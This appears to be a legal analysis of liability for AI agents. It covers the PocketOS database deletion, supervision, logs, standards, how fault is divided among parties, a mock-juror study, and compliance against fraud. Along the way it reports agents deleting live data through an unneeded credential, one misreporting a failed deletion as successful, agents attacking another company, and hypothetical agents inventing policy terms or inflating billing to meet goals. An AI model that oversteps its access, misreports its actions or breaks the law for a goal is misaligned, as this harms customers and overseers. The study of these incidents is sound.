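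Railway is in a weaker position on this item. When someone deleted a volume through its website, the company waited 48 hours before erasing the data, and the customer could undo the deletion. Deletions through the API took effect at once. Railway had already built the precaution, and it barely burdened customers. Abdelwahab explains that automated deployment programs had long relied on the API carrying out their commands. That is a reason not to require human confirmation for every command, but delaying deletions would barely have affected those programs.

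Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving by text message or email. But an agent could easily type the name, and one with access to the inbox could approve the email. A delay with an undo button doesn't require restricting the agent's access, provided that the agent can't cancel the delay, and it doesn't tire people with constant requests.

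### Who was watching and could stop it

A firm's evidence of supervision should show who was on duty, what alerts they received and how long it took to stop the agent in a drill. Showing that a human was in the loop proves very little if that person only read a weekly summary.

The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to stop it, so the company's lack of a watcher probably didn't cause the loss. Supervision matters more when an agent works for hours or days. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI reported on 21 July that its own agents were responsible. A lawsuit against five AI companies, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), alleges that OpenAI discovered the incident only days after it happened. If so, OpenAI would have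 to explain why hundreds of its agents could attack another company without anyone responding to an alarm.

When harm happens too fast for anyone to intervene, a firm would have to show instead that it can recover. Good proof would be a record of a recent exercise in which it deleted and restored a test database. PocketOS looks weakest on this point. Its newest usable backup was three months old, and a weekly copy with another provider would have limited the loss to a week of bookings. But Crane says Railway advertised its backups as protection while storing them in the same volume as the data. Railway says it also kept separate disaster backups, and that the command only made the ordinary ones look unavailable. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible, so it would need to show that it had practised restoring data.

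### What the system recorded

A good log shows the instructions the agent received, the files it read, each command it sent, the key it used, any approval, and the model version and settings. A system that the agent can't change should write the log. In this case, each company has a different part of the record. PocketOS has the conversation, Cursor's maker may have the full instructions that its software sent to the model, and Railway has the incoming command. Crane and Abdelwahab published the same command, so there is no dispute about what the agent sent.

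The agent's explanation is much less reliable. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had "violated every principle". Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that AI systems produce such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation so far, and that agents can be sycophantic. An angry user would expect an apology. In the *Agents of Chaos* experiment, one agent also reported a deletion as successful when it had failed. The PocketOS "confession" can still help show what the model had been told. If the rule it quotes matches the company's files word for word, the model had probably received that rule before breaking it.

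A firm can still win a case if its logs are missing. In US federal courts, a judge can tell the jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the firm only if the firm destroyed them to keep them from the other side. EU law is stricter, because courts presume a defect when a developer disobeys a disclosure order.

### What the firm fixed after warnings

The strongest evidence that a firm has fixed a problem with its agent is a dated report of the problem, a change to the system, and a repeat of the original test showing that the problem is gone. Adding "never do this again" to the agent's instructions is a weak response if the agent still has the same access credentials.

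There were warnings before April 2026. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted data from a customer's live database. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reported that Replit then introduced automatic separation of development and live databases, improved its system for undoing changes and began work on a mode in which the agent could only plan. By April 2026, these precautions were publicly known and not unusual.

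Crane lists earlier incidents with Cursor, including one in December 2025 after which a Cursor team member acknowledged a critical bug in how the product enforced its planning mode. The list is good evidence that Cursor's maker had notice. It could also hurt PocketOS, because if PocketOS knew of these incidents before April, it had reason to look for stray keys. The reply in the *Critical incident* thread calls destructive commands outside a project's folder "a known issue". A court would need to know when Cursor's maker learned of the issue and what it did next.

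Within days of the accident, Railway changed its API so that all deletions can be undone for 48 hours. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant can't use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, because firms might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. The claimant could use the change to show that delaying deletions was feasible if Railway disputed that, but wouldn't need to, because Railway's website delayed them before the accident.

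A firm that ignores warnings may be more than negligent. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes an allegation that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the *New York Times* reported OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the attack. If the claimants prove this, the firm's fault looks more like recklessness.

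### Which standards a court would use

To decide whether a firm's evidence is good enough, a court needs something to compare it with. Because there is so little custom, both sides will rely on statutes and published standards.

Statutes have the most force. In many US states, a firm that breaks a safety law without an excuse is automatically negligent if the law was meant to prevent the kind of accident that happened and protect the kind of person who was harmed. Obeying the law is good evidence of care but not a complete defence, since a reasonable firm may need to do more than the law requires. Whether a firm followed a voluntary standard is only evidence of whether it took reasonable care.

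| Benchmark | Who it covers | Binding? | What it could prove in a negligence case |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Any organisation | No | Whether the firm looked for risks in a recognised way |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that adopts it | No | Whether the firm had a working system for managing AI |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of "high-risk" systems | Yes, once it applies | Whether an EU deployer met its statutory duties |
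| California's SB 53 | The largest developers of advanced models | Yes | Which dangers the developer knew of and what it promised to do |
| White House accord | Six companies | No | Which controls the signers considered feasible |

Under the framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, organisations should assign responsibility for AI risks and identify, measure and manage them. The framework doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so a firm that follows it may still have to justify accepting 50 possible failures a year. In 2026 NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative and asked for comments on how agents should identify themselves and prove what they are authorised to do. Such a standard would be directly relevant to cases like PocketOS, where Railway could not tell from a valid key who was using it or for what.

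Some states give the NIST framework more legal weight. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 gives a firm a defence if it substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI and discovers its own violation through an internal review. The law applies only to cases that the state attorney general brings, so it wouldn't protect a deployer from an ordinary negligence claim.

ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, describes how an organisation should manage AI. Independent auditors can certify that a firm meets it. The certificate covers the firm's procedures, not the safety of any particular agent. PocketOS could have had a good procedure for approving AI tools and still have left a key in the wrong file.

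Article 26 of the EU AI Act is closer to the list of evidence above. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people with the authority to oversee the system, monitor it, suspend it if it seems dangerous, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. A coding or bookkeeping agent would usually not be high-risk, so for an ordinary office agent Article 26 is more useful as a model of good practice than as a source of liability.

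Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades oversight while the developer is using it internally. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. But a developer that promised in its framework to isolate its test environments and didn't would have trouble arguing against a private claimant that isolation was an unreasonable demand. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so the frameworks may not help in a case over a lost customer database.

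The White House accord has no legal force of its own. President Trump published the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on 29 September 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Duball adds that the controls should monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and that nobody announced a way to enforce the promises. Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

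A claimant could still cite the accord against a signer that had no outside auditor a year later. The auditors' reports might be even more useful, if a court ordered the company to hand them over. A separate framework from August 2026, under which the government reviews new models, will probably play little part in lawsuits. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration didn't plan to publish it, and a claimant can't easily hold a firm to a standard the public hasn't seen.

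### The Senate proposals

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would create a federal duty of care for AI developers. Companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of unsafe models. Stan (2026) wrote on 14 September, in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, that nobody had published the bill's text.

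The duty would cover only the most advanced models and the worst harms, so it would probably not help PocketOS's customers. The draft would also override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, it could remove SB 53 as a benchmark or, if it also overrode ordinary tort law, leave some claimants worse off than they are now.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, covers agents that shop and manage accounts for consumers. It would open large platforms to these agents and set duties for the companies that provide them. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, those companies would have to use the care of an ordinarily prudent person, follow users' instructions, avoid foreseeable harm and keep auditable records in real time. They would register with the FTC, which could remove those that didn't comply.

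If a recognised body certified an agent, the law would presume that its provider complied with these duties, but an opponent could rebut this with evidence. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user asking for "a good hotel in New York" and getting a much more expensive booking than expected. If the agent were certified, the user or the FTC would have to show that it hadn't followed instructions in this case, and the records the bill requires would help them do so. The bill doesn't specify who should bear the loss when an agent acts without authorisation. A presumption that a provider complied with the Act also isn't necessarily a presumption that it took reasonable care under state law.

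### Whether certification should protect a firm

Certification would help firms that can't judge an agent themselves. A dentist has no practical way to run 3,000 tests on a scheduling agent, but can check that it has a certificate. If the certificate also gave some protection in court, more firms would buy certified agents and more makers would submit to testing. That protection could also keep jurors from judging careful firms in hindsight. Ohio has had a similar law for data breaches since 2018, which gives a company a defence to certain tort claims if it can prove that its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework.

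A certificate is evidence only of what the certifier examined. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone while a German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, was approving its quality system. The EU's highest court later held that certifiers had no general duty to inspect the devices. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has the same limitation, since it covers a firm's management system rather than the agent itself. Certifiers also have a reason to be lenient, because makers usually choose and pay them. In addition, an agent may change several times before the next audit.

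The US Supreme Court has sensibly made a medical device maker's protection from state-law claims depend on how closely the regulator examined the device. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that federal approval barred such claims over a heart catheter because the regulator had examined that device's safety in detail. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it allowed claims over a pacemaker that the regulator had cleared mainly because it was equivalent to an older one. No certifier yet examines AI agents as thoroughly as the regulator examined the catheter, and given the statistics, one that tried would probably struggle to rule out rare failures. That is a strong reason not to give certified agents immunity.

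A rebuttable presumption is easier to defend if it covers only what the certifier tested and ends when the maker significantly changes the model or its tools. The presumption should protect the maker only for the agent's design, and the deployer only for its choice of agent. A certifier can't know which keys a customer will leave in its files. If Cursor had been certified in April 2026, the certificate would have been some evidence that PocketOS chose its agent sensibly, but no evidence about the token or the three-month-old backup.

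## How fault is divided among developer, deployer, user and victim

Several parties can be careless in the same accident. In the PocketOS deletion, three companies each controlled something that could have saved the database. A court that finds more than one party at fault has to decide how much of the loss each should bear, and whether the victim should bear some too.

### Who controls what

The three parties behind an agent control different things, and the victim sometimes controls something as well.

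| Party | What it controls | A failure that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, default settings, built-in confirmations, warnings | With its settings unchanged, the agent deletes files without asking |
| Deployer | Accounts, data, spending limits, supervision | An agent that only answers customers' questions can also issue refunds of any size |
| User | The task and the facts the agent needs for it | Someone asks the agent to clear a drive and doesn't mention that another team uses it |
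| Victim | Its own records and precautions | A client ignores two reminders to keep copies |

These failures often occur together. If the agent clears the shared drive, all three failures are factual causes of the loss, because better instructions, narrower permissions or a confirmation step would each have prevented it.

Gabison and Xian draw on the economic theory that liability should fall on whoever could have avoided the accident at the lowest cost. That is often the firm that provides the agent, because users may be unable to recognise or fix a defect. This is a good reason to hold a developer liable for a missing confirmation step, which it can build once for all its customers, but a weak one for overly broad permissions, which a deployer can narrow in a few minutes.

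Gabison and Xian think that when an agent recruits other agents for parts of a job, a bad choice of recruit is more likely to count as poor supervision by the firm than as careless selection. Care in buying the original agent would then be only a partial defence, because the firm never chose the agent that did the damage.

### When a deployer can rely on the developer

Most deployers can't inspect a model, so they have to rely on some of its developer's assurances. A court would probably accept that reliance if the assurance was specific, covered the deployer's use of the agent, and was hard to check. It would also ask whether anything had suggested the assurance was wrong.

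If a developer promises that its agent always asks before deleting files, a bookkeeping firm can test that in an afternoon with dummy files. The firm has no practical way to check a promise that the developer removed the firm's customer records from the training data. It therefore has a much better excuse for relying on the second promise, and if that promise is false, the developer should bear most of the fault. Neither promise excuses the firm for giving the agent access to folders it didn't need.

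### Why a firm can't blame the software

The best-known attempt to avoid liability for a chatbot's statements is Air Canada's, in the Civil Resolution Tribunal case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", which is his phrase, though people often attribute it to the airline. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

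Air Canada also pointed out that another page of the site gave the correct rule. The tribunal saw no reason for a customer to check one part of a website against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

The tribunal applied a negligence standard, but Air Canada gave it no information about how the chatbot worked, so it found a lack of reasonable care with almost no evidence of what the airline had done. A firm with good test records might have done better. The decision was also made in a small claims case and does not bind other courts.

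Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, defends the same result because the opposite rule would reward companies for replacing staff with software.

California has put the rule into a statute, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which Assembly Bill 316 added with effect from 1 January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used AI can no longer argue in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), there were no examples of a defendant succeeding with that argument, so the law probably changes few results today.

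Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that the bill would also exclude evidence about causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault. The enacted text expressly allows it. A California bookkeeping firm therefore can't escape liability by saying that its agent acted alone, but it can use the same facts to argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion or that the developer was mostly to blame. The client still has to prove every element of negligence.

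### The German ruling on Google's AI summaries

A German court went further than the tribunal in *Moffatt* by holding a company responsible without asking whether it had been careless. In LG München I (2026), two related Munich publishers complained about the "AI Overview" that Google showed above its search results. The overview answered "yes" to searches for a publisher's name together with the German word for a scam, and it connected the publishers with dubious companies. None of the pages the overview linked to made that connection.

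German law usually treats a search engine as an indirect participant in other people's statements, responsible only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. On 28 May 2026, the Munich court instead treated the AI summary as Google's own statement, because the AI had composed something new and only Google could influence its algorithms. Google argued that users know they should check AI answers, but the court replied that users' ability to check a false statement doesn't normally excuse whoever made it. The court also worried that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue, since the linked websites had never made the accusation.

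The ruling is an interim order to stop repeating the claims. German law doesn't require fault for such an order, though it normally does for damages. The court noted that the publishers had complained to Google in February and that Google still hadn't compared the summary with its sources. Google might therefore have lost even under a rule that made it responsible only after a warning.

The reasoning fits a company that both builds and runs its AI. A bookkeeping firm that rents an agent has no influence over the agent's algorithms, so a court would need another reason to treat the agent's acts as the firm's own, such as the permissions the firm gave the agent.

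Google was set to appeal the Munich ruling, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). German interim cases can't reach the Federal Court of Justice, but Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, expects that court to take up the issue in a separate unfair-competition case from Hamm. The law firm SKW Schwarz writes that the Munich decision takes a different approach from LG Berlin II (2026), which dealt with a perfume company's trademark claim over AI summaries.

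### Dividing a $100,000 loss

After a US jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault, state law determines how much each defendant can be made to pay. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount owed from any defendant at fault, and that defendant must then try to recover the others' shares from them. Some states combine the two rules. Texas, for example, generally makes a defendant pay the others' shares only if its own exceeds 50%.

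Suppose deleting the invoices costs the bookkeeping firm's client $100,000, and the client has a valid negligence claim. The jury finds the client 10% at fault for ignoring reminders to keep copies, the developer 30% for letting the agent delete files without asking, and the firm 60% for the permissions it gave the agent. The firm is bankrupt, so only the developer can pay.

| Rule | What the client gets from the developer |
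|---|---|
| Proportionate liability | $30,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $90,000 |
| Joint and several liability only above 50% fault | $30,000 |
| Proportionate liability, with the bankrupt firm's share reallocated | $75,000 |

In the last row, the client and the developer split the firm's unpaid $60,000 in proportion to their fault, which is 1 to 3, so the developer pays an extra $45,000 and the client loses $15,000. If the firm could pay its share, the client would receive $90,000 under all of these rules, so the choice between them matters only when somebody can't pay.

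The table applies comparative negligence, which reduces the client's award by its own share of fault. Under the older rule of contributory negligence, which Maryland's highest court kept in 2013, a client even 1% at fault gets nothing. Many states reduce the award but bar recovery entirely once the client's fault passes a cut-off. A client found exactly 50% at fault could recover up to $50,000 in a state that bars recovery only above 50%, but nothing in a state that bars it at 50%.

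### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

In May 2026, Colorado passed a law that replaces its earlier AI Act and takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* explains that the law divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, whereas the AI LEAD Act would usually release the deployer.

The rule covers only claims brought under state anti-discrimination law about important decisions that automated technology materially influenced. It might help an applicant whom a screening tool unlawfully rejected, but it would not apply to deleted invoices or a misdirected payment. Where the rule applies, it makes it harder for an employer and its supplier to shift all the blame to each other.

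Suppliers already face claims over tools that their customers use. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes a case against Workday, which sells human resources software. A court let discrimination claims go ahead on the theory that Workday's screening tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it.

### What mock jurors did with the software's share

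A juror may think the software deserves part of the blame, but a verdict form can't give it any. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, a study from November 2026, tested where that blame goes. The researchers recruited 199 Americans online and gave each of them two of four cases, all with a loss of $100,000:

- **Fake kidnapping.** A fan cloned an influencer's voice with AI and other tools. A scammer used one of the recordings to convince her husband that someone had kidnapped her.
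- **Weight-loss plan.** A man with a kidney condition ignored an AI diet plan's advice to see a doctor and also fasted, as a friend had suggested.
- **Leaked manuscript.** An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced parts of it for strangers.
- **Data loss.** A restaurant owner gave an AI agent the password to a server he shared with an electronics shop and asked it to fix his website. It deleted the shop's records. The shopkeeper managed the server and had ignored two emails recommending backups.

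In the first phase, participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company behind it. In the second, they learned that an AI system is not a legal person and divided the fault among the other three. In the third, they learned how the law converts fault into money and divided the fault again, with a calculator showing what each party would pay or receive.

Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) blamed the AI system in at least one case. They did so most often in the manuscript and data cases, where the system had contributed to the harm.

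"Blame leakage" is the study's term for the AI system's share of the blame going to the victim or the user instead of the company. The amount of leakage depends on how one measures it, and three participants who began with identical answers in the manuscript case show why.

| | Author (victim) | AI company | Editor (user) | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first phase | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
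| First participant, second phase | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second participant, second phase | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third participant, second phase | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first participant moved the AI system's whole share to the company. The second divided it among the three parties in proportion to their existing shares. The third assigned more blame to the author and the editor than before, and less to the company. The author could recover up to $90,000 under the first participant's answer but only $75,000 under the third's.

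If the company should take over the AI system's entire share, the second and third participants both show leakage, and so do 71 of the 97 answers that blamed the AI, or 73%. If the share should be spread proportionally, only the third does, and the figure drops to 26 of 95, or 27%. (The researchers left out two answers that gave the AI system all the blame, because there was nothing to scale up.)

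Each measure has some support in existing law. Courts usually add an employee's fault to the employer's. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania court added an employee's 19% to the employer's 45%, which put the employer over the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. By that analogy, 73% is the right figure. But when a party can't pay, courts and statutes that reallocate its share usually do so proportionally, which supports 27%. The lower figure is better evidence that jurors changed their minds about who was more to blame, since the second participant only did arithmetic.

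### Whether liability thresholds changed the verdicts

The third phase tested whether jurors adjust their findings to get a result they want. For example, a participant who felt sorry for the shopkeeper could lower his fault from 50% to 49%, raising his award from nothing to $51,000. One participant did this and gave the same reasons as before.

Such changes were rare. Participants who had learned about a threshold crossed it in 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 for those who hadn't. Nine of those ten answers favoured the victim. Across the four rules, learning about a threshold increased findings on the victim's side of the threshold by about 4 percentage points, but no single rule had a statistically significant effect.

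No participant who crossed a threshold mentioned the money. One participant raised the AI company's share in the manuscript case from 10% to 51%, exactly the threshold, after assuming that the company had led the editor to believe the manuscript would be safe. The case description included no such assurance. This answer is weak evidence that a developer's promises could matter a great deal to a jury.

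### The proposed exception

The study proposes that companies and users who carelessly deploy or use generative AI should be jointly and severally liable, even in states that otherwise prefer proportionate liability. Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for spills of hazardous substances. If a jury shifted the AI system's share of the blame to a user with no money, the victim could still collect from the company.

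The exception would not help where the blame moved only to the victim, which happened in 23 of the 97 answers. It could also make a developer only 5% at fault pay a blameless victim the whole $100,000. According to the study, this might slow down smaller firms, but the stronger incentive for safety justifies it. Reallocating the unpaid share would burden the developer less where the victim was also at fault, because the victim would absorb part of it.

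The researchers think jurors are unlikely to invent fault to make a rich company pay. Their results are consistent with that but don't establish it. For joint and several liability, the estimated effect was 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.4 to 7.5, so a moderate effect remains possible.

The sample and design of the study are further reasons for caution. All participants had at least a bachelor's degree and had completed at least 100 earlier online studies, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey gave up. Participants worked alone from a one-paragraph description, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and argue with one another. Asking about the AI system's fault may also have suggested to some participants that it could be at fault.

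The experiment also can't show how jurors would divide fault between a developer and a deployer, because the same company built and ran the AI system in every case. In the data case, the restaurant owner, whom the study calls the user, also gave the agent access to the server. The study leaves the division between developer and deployer mostly to contracts.

### Contracts between firms

Firms can agree in advance who will bear a loss. In an indemnity, one firm promises to reimburse the other for certain claims, and a liability cap limits how much one firm can recover from the other. Gabison and Xian explain that developers want these terms because they can't predict how customers will use an agent, so they can't estimate the risk.

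Suppose instead that the bookkeeping firm is solvent and pays $1,000 a month for its agent, under a contract that caps the developer's liability to the firm at a year's fees, or $12,000. The client collects its $90,000 from the firm under joint and several liability. The developer's share of the fault is worth $30,000, but if the cap is enforceable and covers this claim, the firm can recover only $12,000 from the developer and bears the remaining $78,000 itself. The cap does not change what the client receives.

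The client never agreed to the cap, so it could also sue the developer directly for the $90,000. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, quoted by PYMNTS, warns that such terms "do not bind consumers or regulators". The developer might recover what it paid through an indemnity from its customer, but if that customer could not pay, the developer would bear the loss. Developers therefore have good reason to require their customers to carry insurance.

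A liability cap in the client's own contract with the bookkeeping firm may well be valid, because the client did agree to that contract, but the firm would have to prove the term. Air Canada also relied on its conditions of carriage, but it never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant part, and the defence failed.

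## A compliance programme designed for intent-based liability

A firm can use a contract to pass the cost of a civil claim to another firm, but not a criminal conviction. A firm that fears prosecution needs a compliance programme, meaning standing arrangements for preventing, detecting and correcting breaches of law. If courts can convict a firm only for what its people meant or knew, the programme has to control what staff tell the agent to do and how they react when they learn something is wrong.

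A hypothetical home insurer uses an agent to read customers' emails, decide on refund requests of up to $200 and pay the ones it accepts. The agent handles 40,000 requests a year, mostly from people who cancelled a policy early or paid twice. The most serious criminal risk is that it refuses valid requests by inventing policy terms, such as a rule that refunds expire after 14 days. An employee who did this on purpose would be committing fraud. If the agent does it, liability under an intent-based law depends on whether anyone at the insurer wanted it or knew about it.

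### Instructions and goals

The insurer should write down what the agent may do and specifically forbid the crimes it is most likely to commit. "Quote only terms that appear in the customer's policy" is a better rule than "obey the law". An article on Mondaq gives the hypothetical example of a struggling hospital that tells its billing agent to maximise receipts and avoid breaking the law. After some months, the agent concludes that the hospital needs more money to survive and starts using billing codes that inflate government payments. In the article's other example, a trading firm gives its agent similar instructions. The agent concludes that spoofing is legal because it learned from a version of the US Code that predates the explicit ban.

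According to the article, nobody at either firm knowingly committed a crime, and they were negligent at worst. So the instructions would help both firms in court, even though they prevented nothing.

The hospital's bigger mistake was the goal it set. The insurer should ban goals that an agent can reach more easily by breaking the law, such as minimising refunds, and score the agent on whether its decisions match the policy. It should apply the same rule to staff, because if the claims manager's bonus rises with every refused refund, a prosecutor can show the jury a motive.

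Vague goals also tempt people who would never order a fraud outright. WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) cites behavioural research suggesting that handing work to AI makes dishonesty feel less wrong, especially when people ask only for an outcome, such as a positive update for investors. A manager who would not tell an agent to "lie to customers" may still tell it to "bring refunds down by a fifth". Someone outside the claims department should therefore approve each change to the agent's goals and record the reason.

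### Who can direct the agent

Only named employees should be able to change the agent's standing instructions, and the system should keep every earlier version. It should also screen their prompts for requests such as "find a reason to refuse this one", and customers' emails for prompt injections. But if a customer tricks the agent into paying, the insurer would be the victim of a theft.

Screening will catch only crude requests. A manager who asks for "firmer" decisions might mean something lawful, and a reviewer can tell only by looking at what the agent did next. A flagged prompt also gives the firm information, and unread alerts would look bad at a trial, so somebody has to read each one and decide what to do.

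### Training and staff warnings

The people who set the agent's goals and handle complaints need training most. They should know that a language model's output can include invented policy terms, worded confidently, but they don't have to understand how the model works. A useful exercise would be to give them ten refusals, three of them based on invented terms, and see how many of the three they find.

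WilmerHale points out that training can also be evidence against the people who receive it. A manager who has taken the course can hardly claim to have trusted the agent completely. A lawyer thinking only about the next trial might see this as a reason to skip training, but it is a poor one because training also makes the offence less likely.

Suppose a complaints handler notices that six customers have mentioned a 14-day rule that doesn't exist. Her warning should reach someone who can stop the agent, not only the manager whose bonus depends on refusals. Under the US Sentencing Guidelines, which federal judges consult when sentencing companies, an effective programme lets staff report possible crimes without fear of retaliation and gives the people who run it direct access to the board or one of its committees. The insurer can test its reporting channel by sending a dummy warning and timing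 how long it takes to reach the right person.

If nobody answers the complaints handler, she may go to the government. The Justice Department's fraud division is setting up a whistleblower programme to attract tips about business fraud, according to *Whistleblower program coming to DOJ's fraud division, McDonald says in memo* (Appel, 2026).

### Acting once the firm knows

The insurer's legal position changes when the head of compliance confirms the complaints handler's report. Until then, the false refusals may have been an accident. If the agent keeps sending them for another month after that, people at the firm are knowingly letting it do so.

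The programme should specify in advance who can stop the agent and how. The insurer could let the agent keep paying the requests it accepts and send every proposed refusal to a person, which would stop the false statements at once with little delay for most customers. It should then preserve the records, find the customers who received false refusals, pay them and find out why the agent invented the rule.

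Repaying customers doesn't undo a crime. If the claims manager had known for months, repayment would help the insurer only when it asked for leniency.

### Leniency is not a defence

In the US, a compliance programme mostly earns a firm leniency rather than a defence. A court must acquit a defendant who establishes a defence, whereas leniency depends on a prosecutor's or judge's discretion, and the firm has still committed the crime. If the claims manager deliberately uses the agent to cheat customers for the insurer's benefit, the insurer can be guilty of fraud even though it had forbidden this and trained him not to do it.

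| Stage | Who decides | What a good programme can do for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Charging | Prosecutor | Help persuade the prosecutor not to charge, or to settle on easier terms |
| Trial | Jury | Support the argument that nobody meant or knew of the fraud |
| Sentencing | Judge | Reduce the fine |
| Settlement | Prosecutor | Help avoid an outside monitor |

At trial, the programme can contribute to an acquittal only by casting doubt on the state of mind the prosecutor has to prove.

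Federal prosecutors use the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) to assess whether a programme is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. They consider the programme as it stood at the time of the offence and as it stands when they decide on charges, so a firm can earn some credit for improvements it makes in between. Under the Guidelines, one failure doesn't prove that a programme was generally ineffective, and small firms' programmes can be less formal.

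The September 2024 version added questions about AI. Prosecutors ask how the firm assessed the technology's effect on its ability to obey criminal law, how it guards against misuse by insiders, what standard of human decision-making it compares the AI with, and how quickly it can detect and correct bad decisions. More generally, they compare what the firm spends on technology to make money with what it spends on detecting risks, which could embarrass many firms that use agents. An insurer that paid $2 million for its agent and has one part-time employee checking refusals would struggle to justify the difference.

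On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced a supplement for "Super Intelligence", now the Trump administration's official term for AI. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, explains that the memo leaves the elements of every offence unchanged. Unexpected behaviour by an AI system is not in itself a crime, but handing a task to the system doesn't protect a guilty company. Under most statutes, weak controls don't necessarily prove a guilty mind, but there are exceptions such as the Bank Secrecy Act, which deals with money laundering.

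Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that, under the memo, technical permissions and instructions to "follow the law" are not enough by themselves to show that a programme is effective. The insurer's written rules may help it at trial but earn it little credit with prosecutors, who also consider whether its controls were a reasonable response to the risk. Carelessness can therefore affect how leniently prosecutors treat a firm even where it isn't enough to convict the firm.

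Under the memo, detecting misconduct early enough for the firm to fix and report it is strong evidence in a compliance programme's favour. In December 2025, Todd Blanche, now the Attorney General, set out a plan for a single department-wide policy on firms that report their own misconduct (Holland & Knight, 2025). He said the department should reward law-abiding companies that learn from their mistakes.

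### The incentive not to know

The main weakness of an intent rule is that it can reward ignorance. Suppose the agent refuses 4,000 requests a year, 800 of them wrongly. At $60 each, the insurer keeps $48,000 that belongs to its customers. They could claim it under their policies, but those who believe in the 14-day rule probably won't.

The problem would be easy to find. One refusal in five is wrong, so a random sample of 20 has about a 99% chance of including at least one mistake (1 − 0.8²⁰). If checking 20 refusals a month costs $6,000 a year, an insurer that checks and then pays what it owes is $54,000 a year worse off than one that never checks. The insurer that never checks has committed no intent-based crime as long as nobody knows about the mistakes.

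The law could remove this advantage by punishing deliberate ignorance. A $1 million fine would outweigh a year's gain only if the chance of conviction were above 5.4%.

The same incentive applies to records. WilmerHale notes that stored prompts give investigators a new source of evidence about what employees intended. A firm can avoid creating some of this evidence through "zero data retention", where the model's supplier doesn't store prompts and answers. The memo names this as a choice that prosecutors should test for reasonableness, according to Robinson. The insurer may have a good reason to do this, since its customers' emails contain private information. It could protect that information and still preserve evidence by keeping its own log with restricted access.

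But the memo imposes no duty to keep records. A firm without them may lose leniency, but it needs leniency only if a prosecutor can prove the crime, which is harder without the records. Honest firms therefore have much more reason to follow this guidance than firms with wrongdoing to conceal.

### Where wilful blindness and recklessness fall short

The doctrine of wilful blindness covers the clearest abuse. If the claims manager reads the complaints handler's report, believes it is probably right and cancels the monthly sample so that nobody can confirm it, the law treats him as if he knew. The doctrine doesn't cover an insurer that never thought of taking a sample.

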